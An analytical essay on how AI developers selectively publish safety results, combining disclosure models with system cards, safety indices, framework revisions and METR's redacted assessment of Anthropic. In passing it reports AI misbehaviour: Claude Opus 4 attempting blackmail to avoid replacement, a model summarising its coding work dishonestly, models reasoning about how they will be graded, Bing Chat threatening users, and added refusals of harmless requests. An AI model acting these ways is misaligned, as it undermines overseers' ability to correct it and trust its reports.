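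The contractor does best with a noisy metric. In the last row, the mark is accurate for a quarter of jobs and random for the rest. Only 40% of marked jobs cost more than $80,000, but that is still enough for the client to offer $100,000 for all of them. The contractor makes a large profit on the cheaper jobs that carry the mark by chance. The client gains less than with an accurate metric, but slightly more than with none. In other cases, the agent would hide an accurate metric but reveal a noisy one, so allowing noise benefits both sides.

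By analogy, a developer might readily tell a regulator what share of its users attempt jailbreaks, because this shows how hard its job is, but might not mention a measure showing that it could cheaply prevent many of the remaining harmful answers. The model is about payment for work rather than trust in a product, so it helps explain which kinds of metric a developer brings up, but not why it would publish only some values of a metric that everyone knows about.

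### Where to draw the line between harmless and harmful

A developer can also change its harm rate without running another test, by changing what counts as harmful. Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, show how much difference this can make. They gave five AI systems 480 prompts that sought dangerous biomedical information under a pretext, such as writing a scientific paper, and graded each answer as a refusal, general concepts only, technical details, or a complete procedure.

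| System | Complete procedure | Technical details or worse | General concepts or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 4.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.8% | 49.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 36.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 21.5% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 9.2% | 15.4% |

All three columns come from the same answers. For Claude Sonnet 5, one definition counts 74 answers as harmful, a rate of 15.4%, while another counts only one, a rate of 0.2%. Zhu and colleagues use the middle definition as their main measure but publish all three rates. A developer that saw the results first could choose the definition that suited it and publish only that rate.

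Stating the definition helps readers only partly, because they can't convert a rate under one definition into a rate under another. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 74 times as many answers in the broadest category as in the narrowest, while Qwen 3.7 Max gave about 16 times as many. The ranking can also change with the definition. Qwen 3.7 Max has the highest rate under the two broader definitions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest rate of complete procedures. That reversal rests on 28 answers against 19, so it may be due to chance.

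## What do AI developers publish, and which pattern does it fit?

The disclosure models make different predictions about what outsiders should see and what they would find if they ran their own test on every AI model, including those with no published harm rate.

| Developers' behaviour | What outsiders would see | What their own test would find |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing everything | good and bad results | roughly the published rates |
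| Cut-off rule | only good results, including the very best | mostly higher rates where developers published nothing |
| Middle band | only moderate results | many very low and very high rates where developers published nothing |
| Choosing among tests | good results, on tests that vary between developers | higher rates than developers published |

A developer that had committed to a middle band would also give exact figures for moderate results and use vague words for very good and very bad ones.

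### Who publishes risk results at all

Developers publish far more about what their models can do than about the harm those models might cause. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's main model as of May 2025. Twelve published tests of their model's capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Three published a measure of how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

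Seven of the companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new and some of the others were stricter, so part of the fall may be due to the changed indicators.

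So at least eight companies published capability results but no risk results at release. They knew how to run tests and publish what they found, but outsiders can't tell whether they had any risk results to hide. In Dye's model, this uncertainty lets developers keep bad results hidden. The index also records only whether a company published, so a harm rate of 0.1% and one of 9% would earn the same point.

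The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The index measures how much they publish, so their scores don't show a middle band, which is about the choice of results to publish.

Comparing two sets of grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a rough way to check whether safer companies publish more. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The "current harms" grade includes safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use. The "information sharing" grade includes published instructions to models, voluntary commitments and incident reports.

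| Company | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D |
| Z.ai | C- | D |
| Meta | D- | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| Mistral | F | D- |

The three companies with the best grades for current harms also share the most. If the safest companies were hiding excellent results, we would expect them to share less. But this is weak evidence, because the same experts graded both harms and sharing, and neither grade is a harm rate. A company that takes safety seriously may also publish more because it has more to report.

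### Before or after safeguards

A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to learn what it could do for someone who got past them, and again afterwards, to learn how often the safeguards work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that either result can mislead without the other. A model may refuse every dangerous request but still have dangerous skills, which a jailbreak or a theft of the model would expose. It is also possible for a model to answer dangerous requests but know too little to help.

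Their review covered models that are now old, and it found that companies rarely reported both results.

| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | figures | figures |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | whether a version that rarely refuses crossed set thresholds | nothing |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | nothing | tests of dangerous capabilities, and a statement that refusals had increased |
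| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | nothing | brief results on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, V3 | nothing | nothing |

Meta published one sentence on weapons risks for Llama 3.1, without making clear which version it had tested.

If companies chose the more flattering of the two tests, they would usually publish the one with safeguards. Google and Alibaba did, but Anthropic published the one without safeguards, which gives more alarming results. Companies may have reported whichever test they were used to running. Anthropic has since come closer to reporting both, by publishing harm rates for Claude Fable 5.1 with and without added safety instructions. But even the higher rate is for a model that Anthropic had already trained to refuse harmful requests.

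### What the system cards contain

In 2025, some leading developers released models with no safety document. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes one such launch, in July. xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, reporting that the model refused almost all harmful requests with added safeguards. A developer with a cut-off rule might stay silent in this way until its safeguards had brought the harm rate down, but the delay might also mean that the developer was merely late with its paperwork.

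Fortune reported similar doubts about Google's short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro the same year. An outside expert couldn't tell whether Google had not finished its safety tests or was withholding the results. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

By 2026, leading developers were publishing documents much more regularly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 Gemini model cards dated 2026. The main question now is what developers leave out of these documents.

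Many of the harm rates that developers publish are exact, and some are very low. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025), for example, reports an "answer rate", which is the share of harmful requests that the model helped with.

| Test | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 7% | 5% |
| The same, with a jailbreak from the user | 2% | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the standing instructions | 2% | 0% |
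| AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for AI agents | 14% | 4% |

xAI rounds to whole percentages, so 0% could be anything below 0.5%. Oddly, jailbreaks made the model less likely to help, perhaps because they are easy to recognise. Half of these rates are 2% or lower, and Anthropic published a rate of 0.5% for its consumer site. A developer using a middle band would have withheld such results, so these figures are the clearest evidence against one. They don't rule it out, since a developer could still be hiding excellent results on other tests.

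Developers also describe results in words, and these descriptions seem at first to fit the committed middle band better. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer", and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) again reports that the model refuses almost all harmful chat requests. At the bad end, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic's card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model refused malicious coding requests more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

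However, these phrases come from summaries, and the same document sometimes gives the exact figures elsewhere. xAI gives its refusal rates in a table, and Anthropic's "somewhat more often" for Fable 5.1 turned out to mean 5.3%. Under a committed middle band, readers would get only the vague word.

Some results are missing. Google DeepMind states in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) that it lists results for "some of" its internal safety tests. This is unusually informative because it confirms that other results exist. By the unravelling argument, readers should assume that the missing results are bad. But few readers are likely to ask about tests they can't name, and Google DeepMind may have left some results out because the tests were redundant or unfinished.

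Meta mentioned weapons-related tests in its Llama 4 model card but did not disclose their methods or scope, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

A developer can also report a single finding incompletely. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how its answers will be graded. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that the GPT-6 Astra card seems to compare Astra's rate of metagaming with that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on only three tests. For one experiment, OpenAI also left out how often Sol behaved correctly after metagaming. The critic could estimate that rate only because Sol had metagamed in nearly every run.

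Developers sometimes correct such documents. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its description of the limits of its alignment tests and recorded the change in a public log.

In other cases the failure is public, but the developer withholds the explanation. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. The disclosure models barely apply here, because in them the only thing to learn is a number. The useful information in this case was which technical and management decisions led to the behaviour.

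### Bad numbers that developers published anyway

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one test scenario. The model was acting as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The 84% figure comes from a version in which the emails said the replacement shared the model's values but was more capable.

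Anthropic published this result, which none of the patterns of selective disclosure predicts. Under a cut-off rule it would have withheld a result this bad, and if it disclosed only results in a middle band, it would have withheld one this extreme. A company choosing tests to look safe would have chosen a different scenario. A developer that published everything would have published this result, but one figure can't show that Anthropic withheld no others.

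The figure is easier to reconcile with a cut-off rule if readers didn't treat it as a harm rate. Anthropic had built the scenario to put the model under pressure, and few customers would conclude that their own assistant was 84% likely to blackmail them. If the result barely changed the harm that customers expected, publishing it cost Anthropic little on that count. (The company may also have had reasons to publish that the models leave out.)

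Less dramatic bad results are harder to explain away because they come from ordinary safety tests. xAI published the 14% result for Grok 4.1 with extended reasoning, although it could have published only the 4% result without it. Anthropic published a harm rate for Fable 5.1 that was worse than the rates for its four predecessors in the comparison. Since both companies were still promoting these models, a strict cut-off rule fits these disclosures only if the cut-off was quite high.

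Other bad numbers describe a model that the developer is replacing. OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks next to Astra's much higher one. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's card showing that Fable 5 summarised its coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time in one test, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A poor score for the old model makes the new one look better, so these figures are compatible with a cut-off rule. It would be more informative to know whether the developer published the poor score, or even ran the test, when the older model was new.

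### Can readers tell whether a number is good?

Even an exact figure may not show how safe a model is. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines whether outsiders can use documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim of safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where they can't, they have to rely on the company's judgement.

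This problem is clearest in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score is bad news. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 had not reached its "high" risk threshold, without explaining which scores would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated computer networks, but Sonnet had already beaten two of them.

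These companies did publish results that could look alarming, which doesn't fit a simple cut-off rule. But without a stated threshold, readers can't tell an alarming score from a reassuring one, so publishing a bad score harms the developer less. Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, rarely include such a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

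The scores also depend on how hard the developer tries to bring out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. On one set of Meta's cyberattack tests, other researchers raised the success rate from 5% to 100% with a better set-up. In both cases, the weaker method made the model look safer. A developer can therefore get a flattering result without choosing among tests if it stops improving its testing method early.

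### What developers leave out when they revise their promises

Safety frameworks are a rare case where outsiders can see what developers leave out, because old and new versions are usually public. Outsiders can compare the versions and check whether the developer's own account of the revision mentions each change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) did this for twelve revisions by seven developers, following 710 commitments from one version to the next.

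Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed, such as a list or a blog post. Those eight revisions contained 392 substantive changes. The accounts missed 64% of these changes under a strict standard, which requires that readers can learn both what kind of commitment changed and in which direction. They missed 30% if any mention of the kind of commitment is enough.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the strict standard, developers failed to announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had illustrated its threshold for AI that speeds up research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. It replaced this with a reference to "historical rates" and announced that it had sharpened its thresholds.

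This leans toward a cut-off rule, since developers are more likely to omit bad news. But under a strict cut-off rule, they would announce every strengthened commitment and no weakened ones. They left out about half of the strengthened commitments and announced 30% of the weakened ones, so many of the omissions look like poor record-keeping. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and suggests that the people who write these accounts may be enthusiastic about the new measures they helped introduce.

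The difference between 70% and 52% would be unlikely to arise by chance, and it is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. The coding is less certain because Claude models helped with the first round and did all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models mostly agreed with the final codes on the direction of changes, but agreed less often on whether the developer had announced them.

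The study covers commitments rather than measurements, so it can't establish how developers treat harm rates. But it shows that the question is much easier to answer when outsiders can see what a company didn't mention.

### Why a middle band is hard to detect

Suppose all published harm rates were between 2.8% and 5.2%, as in the earlier example of a developer that wanted to appear to have a 4% rate. This could result from disclosing only a middle band, from full disclosure if every model had a rate in that range, or from a cut-off rule at 5.2% if no model had a rate below 2.8%. An outsider would need to know how common rates outside this range are to tell which explanation is right, and can't learn that from the published figures.

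Test design can also produce moderate rates. A test that every leading model passes no longer distinguishes between them, so developers have good reason to replace it with a harder one. MLCommons did something similar when it kept only prompts that some models had already answered unsafely. Very low rates then become rarer, even though nobody is hiding them.

The most useful evidence would come from outsiders who ran the same test on every model. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, a small example, gives average safe rates over several benchmarks of 91.59% for GPT-5.2 and 88.06% for Gemini 3 Pro. These averages include a test of social bias, so they can't be compared directly with the harm rates in system cards. But if outsiders repeated a test that only some developers had reported, they could see what sort of results were missing.

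Outsiders would need many models to tell the middle band from the ordinary cut-off rule. In the running example, with a 75% chance that each developer ran the test, about 34% of the models without a published rate would be below 2.8% if developers used the middle band. Under the cut-off rule the share would be 14%, because some developers with excellent models never tested them. Among ten models without a published rate, an outsider would expect to find three or four below 2.8% under the middle band and one or two under the cut-off rule. But the cut-off rule would still produce three or more about 15% of the time, so even ten models wouldn't be enough, and XSafeAI's comparison of language models covers five.

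Knowing which developers had run the test would help. If all of them had, then under a cut-off rule they would publish every excellent result, so even a few unpublished ones would be strong evidence against that rule.

Outsiders could also look for tests that a developer reported for one model and dropped for the next, then run them on the new model if the prompts are available. The new results should usually be worse than the published ones under a cut-off rule, but sometimes much better under a middle band. However, developers also drop tests that have become too easy, which produces the same pattern of missing excellent results as a middle band. A developer could remove this doubt by giving that reason when it drops the test and publishing the final score.

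Selection among repeated tests is easier to detect. In the earlier example, publishing the lowest of ten results made a true rate of 4% look like 2.7%. One new test of 500 prompts couldn't prove the selection, because chance often produces a gap of 1.3 points between two such figures. But if ten developers all did this, the average gap would be about four times its typical random error.

The most direct evidence would be a complete list of the tests a developer had run, with their results. An auditor with this list could check whether the unpublished results were mostly bad, or whether some were too good.

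## Which real incentives do the models leave out?

In most of the disclosure models, a developer cares about little except the harm rate its audience expects. Real developers also have rivals, lawyers, shareholders and staff who may leak results, and some care about safety for its own sake. Each of these changes how much a developer wants to publish, and sometimes which results it wants to hide.

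### A rival that reacts to warnings

In models with a publishing cost, the cost is usually the same for every developer. In Ding's model, it comes instead from a rival that may speed up its research after reading a warning, which hurts the most advanced developers most.

The first player is a laboratory that has tested its model. It privately learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a hazard, such as an ability to break into widely used software, and whether its research is advanced or ordinary. If it has the evidence, it can stay silent or issue a public warning, which proves that the hazard exists but doesn't directly reveal the laboratory's progress. The rival then keeps to its planned pace or accelerates. The rival gains more from accelerating if the laboratory is advanced, because it has a lead to close, and less after a warning, because rushing is then riskier.

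In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with evidence of a hazard are advanced, compared with 10% of those without. A rival that accelerates gains 10, in arbitrary units, if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. Either way it loses 3, or 6 after a warning, so a rival that has read a warning accelerates only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. The laboratory gains 4 from a warning but loses between 0 and 12 preparing it, with every amount in that range equally likely. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and an ordinary one loses 1.

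In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after some warnings but not all. If it never accelerated, advanced and ordinary laboratories would warn equally often, so a warning would mean a 70% chance that the laboratory was advanced, and the rival would gain by accelerating. If it always accelerated, advanced laboratories would warn only when preparing the warning cost less than 1, and ordinary ones when it cost less than 3. The chance would then be 44%, and the rival would do better not to accelerate. It therefore accelerates after 61% of warnings, which keeps the chance at exactly 60%, where it is indifferent between accelerating and not. Although both kinds of laboratory hold the same evidence, only 18% of the advanced ones with evidence warn, compared with 28% of the ordinary ones, because the advanced ones have more to lose if the rival accelerates.

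Suppose a subsidy for reporting raises the value of a warning from 4 to 7:

| | Warning worth 4 | Warning worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories with evidence that warn | 18% | 33% |
| Ordinary laboratories with evidence that warn | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that a laboratory that warns is advanced | 60% | 61% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the risk of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 |

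The larger reward persuades more laboratories to warn, and the number of advanced laboratories among them grows proportionally faster. If the rival's behaviour didn't change, a warning would become a stronger sign that a laboratory is advanced. The rival therefore accelerates more often, which discourages just enough advanced laboratories from warning to bring the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory back to 60%. This continues until the rival accelerates after every warning. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and how advanced the laboratories issuing them were would see almost no change.

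In the example, a warning lowers the risk of an accident by three points because defenders act on it, while acceleration by the rival raises the risk by four. Warnings therefore help only if the rival accelerates after fewer than three-quarters of them. Letting laboratories also warn defenders privately works much better than a larger subsidy. Some advanced laboratories use the private channel, and the rival then accelerates after only 8% of public warnings. This makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, even though the private channel reaches fewer defenders.

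These incentives reduce disclosure only if the rival can catch up. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, so an advanced laboratory would have a reason to publish.

Ding treats the hazard as either present or absent, so a warning can't show how dangerous the model is. A score can, and if more advanced models score higher, a rival can also infer the laboratory's progress from an exact score. Suppose scores are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and the rival accelerates if it expects a score above 6. If laboratories publish exact scores, the rival accelerates whenever a score exceeds 6. If every laboratory with a score above 2 says only "above 2", the rival expects a score of 6 and keeps to its planned pace. Defenders still learn that there is a problem, but not how serious it is. When the hazard is measured on a scale, fear of rivals can therefore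 lead laboratories to issue vague warnings instead of staying silent.

Most customers dislike a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities, so customers and rivals both give the developer a reason to hide its most alarming results. This strengthens the ordinary cut-off rule rather than leading to a middle band.

### Rivals that don't believe the warning

In Ding's model, the rival believes every warning because the evidence is verifiable. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* drops that assumption, so a rival that suspects a laboratory of choosing evidence to exaggerate the risk stops trusting what it shares. The model also includes a "hysteresis trap", in which each laboratory fears losing its position in the race and so waits for too high a level of risk before acting, and even a compelling warning doesn't produce joint action.

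A laboratory can exaggerate a measured rate as easily as it can understate it, by choosing which test results to publish. If a model's true harm rate is 4% and a laboratory runs ten tests of 500 prompts each, the highest result averages about 5.4% and the lowest about 2.7%. A laboratory that wants its warning believed therefore has a reason to publish all ten results, but it has less reason to publish anything if it expects to be disbelieved regardless.

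Rivals can also give a developer a reason to be open. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that could both slow down to avoid a disaster, but there is a delay before either finds out that the other has secretly sped up. If both agree to work at half speed and one works at full speed for six months before the other finds out, the cheater gains a lasting lead equal to three months of full-speed work. If the risk of disaster is too low, no agreement lasts, however short the delay. Otherwise, the length of the delay affects whether an agreement lasts, so a developer that wants its rival to slow down benefits from making its own progress easy to see, for example by letting an outside evaluator monitor its research.

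### A published estimate with redacted evidence

One such evaluator has already worked inside a large developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much faster Anthropic has been improving its models and shows how a company treats a sensitive continuous metric.

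METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. It also reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty.

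Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The agreement let METR tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. So readers know that Anthropic has more evidence, whereas in Dye's model they can't be sure that a silent firm has anything to hide. It is less clear what they should infer from the redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to imply that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

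Fear of rivals explains these redactions better than a wish to look safe, because Anthropic did not redact unwelcome conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the same risk report's section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they note that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. But they saw only the internal risk report, so they may have had fewer commercial secrets to include.

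Midway through the larger assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, so an outside evaluator has incentives of its own.

Anthropic's earlier statement about the same quantity was vaguer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested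 that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A reader who followed the unravelling argument and took the public statement to mean "almost two" would have been about right.

Offering to keep information confidential can show whom a company fears, and a committee of the British House of Commons has made Anthropic such an offer. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined to give the committee the unredacted report, calling the information highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title that commercial sensitivity justifies withholding the material from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by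 11 December. If Anthropic fears only its rivals, providing a confidential copy should do it little harm. But a refusal wouldn't prove that it has something to hide from politicians, because it may doubt that the copy would stay confidential.

### Alarm as advertising

The models also assume that the whole audience prefers a lower number. This assumption fails for dangerous capabilities, because an AI system that can do serious damage can usually do valuable work too. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed that the system had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every leading operating system and browser. The company restricted access and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders patch their systems.

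OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear to market its Claude Mythos model. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers selected customers a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that fear was an effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few trusted hands. The day after the model was announced, Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that it had faced an easier task than a real attacker would, because sandboxing, a standard protection, was switched off in the test. He also argued that openly available models could already do a fair amount of the same work.

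In Anthropic's defence, restricting access meant giving up sales, and defenders could use the warning to fix their software. Ding notes that the company passed details of unpatched flaws to those responsible for fixing them through coordinated disclosure. OpenAI, the accuser, had also decided that some capabilities called for limited access. It had run a restricted cybersecurity programme since February and expanded it shortly after the announcement.

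Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release but gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. A critic could conclude that the danger was never so great, and a defender that the delay had given everyone time to prepare. The two motives are compatible, because a true warning can also be good advertising, which makes a developer more willing to issue it.

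Advertising therefore leads developers to disclose more alarming capability results and fewer dull ones. A developer whose model found no serious flaws would have little to announce, so silence about such a test may mean that the model is weak rather than dangerous. Advertising also rewards impressive figures that are hard to interpret. Anthropic published a survey suggesting that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. By October, Brinsa reports, informal polls put the speed-up from Anthropic's best internal model at twelve times, while METR estimated the speed-up in the company's progress at about two times. A developer could truthfully publish the higher number to impress or the lower one to reassure.

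### Courts and shareholders

A plaintiff can quote a published harm rate in court, and a high rate is more damaging evidence than a low one. The earlier calculations treated this risk as a fixed cost of one point. If publishing a rate instead costs the developer a fifth of that rate, the safest developers lose almost nothing by publishing. A developer at the cut-off t is then indifferent between publishing and staying silent when 1.2t = (10 + t)/2, which gives t = 7.1. Developers therefore publish rates below 7.1%, compared with 8% under the fixed cost.

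Staying silent may not protect the others, however. In American lawsuits, plaintiffs can usually demand relevant internal documents, including unpublished test results, and a company that knew of a danger and didn't warn its customers may be worse off than one that warned them. If a court would see the number anyway, publishing it adds little legal risk. Developers still have a reason not to run the test, which Dye's model leaves out because it assumes that chance decides who has a result. Readers who suspect that developers avoid tests they expect to fail will treat silence as worse news than they otherwise would.

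Liability can also give a developer a reason to hide a very good result. In many American states, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable safer design was available. If a developer publishes a rate of 0.5% for one model and its next model has a rate of 2%, the earlier result may help someone harmed by the next model show this. This is a legal version of the worry that a good result becomes the standard, and it is one of the few ordinary incentives that could lead developers to hide their best results as well as their worst. It is unclear how courts will apply such rules to language models, and a developer would hide a good result for this reason only if it feared the lawsuit more than it valued the extra customers.

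Shareholders can sue too, if a company misleads them about something important to its value. The main American anti-fraud rule for shares covers statements that an omission has made misleading. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided in *Macquarie v. Moab* that silence alone doesn't break that rule. A listed developer that publishes no harm rate is therefore in a safer position than one that runs ten tests and presents the lowest result as typical. Investor lawsuits discourage half-truths, but a cautious company can respond by publishing either more or less. (Documents for a new share offering are different, because leaving out required facts can create liability by itself.)

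### Staff who may speak out

The models assume that a hidden result stays hidden, but employees may reveal it. The running example suggests that this would lead more developers to try hiding their results, rather than push them to publish first. Suppose there is again a 75% chance that the developer ran the test, and staff leak half of all hidden results. A leak only gives the audience the information that publishing would have, so the risk of one is no reason to publish. Leaks also remove some of the worst developers from the silent group, so the audience thinks better of those who remain. The cut-off falls from 6.7% to 6.1%, and the share of tested developers that try to hide their result rises from 33% to 39%. The audience still learns more, because only about 19% of tested developers succeed in hiding it.

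A developer has a reason to publish its result before it leaks if its audience punishes the concealment as well as the result. If a leak hurts the developer as much as one extra point of expected harm would, the cut-off rises to 7.1%. About 29% of tested developers then try to hide their result, and 15% succeed.

Companies can make leaks less likely by restricting what staff may say. In May 2024, after press reports about its exit agreements, OpenAI released most former employees from promises not to criticise the company. Staff are also less likely to leak an unfavourable result than a scandal. They may not risk their careers to reveal a result of 6% instead of 4%, even if the difference matters a lot to customers.

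### Developers that care about safety

Some developers may want the public to know about risks even when this reduces their sales, contrary to the models' assumption that developers always gain from looking safer. This motive could help explain why Anthropic published the 84% blackmail result for Claude Opus 4.

Ding proves that if a laboratory's only gain from issuing warnings is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory itself, its warnings reduce the overall risk, even after counting the rival's acceleration. Otherwise, the laboratory would have no reason to accept the drawbacks of issuing them. This result can fail if warnings are subsidized, because a laboratory may then warn for the money. It can also fail if the laboratory endangers people it doesn't care about, for instance if a warning protects its own customers while the faster race threatens everyone else.

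A developer that only wanted its audience to know the truth would publish every result. One that cares about both truth and sales might want to look half a percentage point safer than it is. It would then hide only rates between about 5.2% and 6.2%, by the earlier reasoning about targets that move with the true rate. That range is half as wide as the one a developer would hide if it wanted to look one point safer.

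Concern for safety doesn't guarantee honesty, though. A developer that wants stricter rules may prefer the public to be more worried than the evidence justifies. If it wants to look one percentage point more dangerous than it is, it hides rates between 2.4% and 4.4%, and its audience takes silence to mean 4.4%. An audience looking for hidden bad news wouldn't expect the withheld results to be moderately reassuring.

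### Safety research that stays inside the company

Developers also decide whether to publish the methods behind their numbers. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. In July 2025, former OpenAI engineer Calvin French-Owen wrote that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished. Some work surely goes unpublished just because writing a paper takes time or the findings are small.

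Competition gives a developer more reason to keep its methods secret than its harm rates, because a rival can use a method directly but learns from a rate only what is possible. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* makes a similar distinction for models that companies use in their own research. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy or push competitors to speed up, so the paper recommends giving summaries to the public and details to regulators or trusted outsiders. It concedes that companies would still run the risk of a regulator finding the details worrying.

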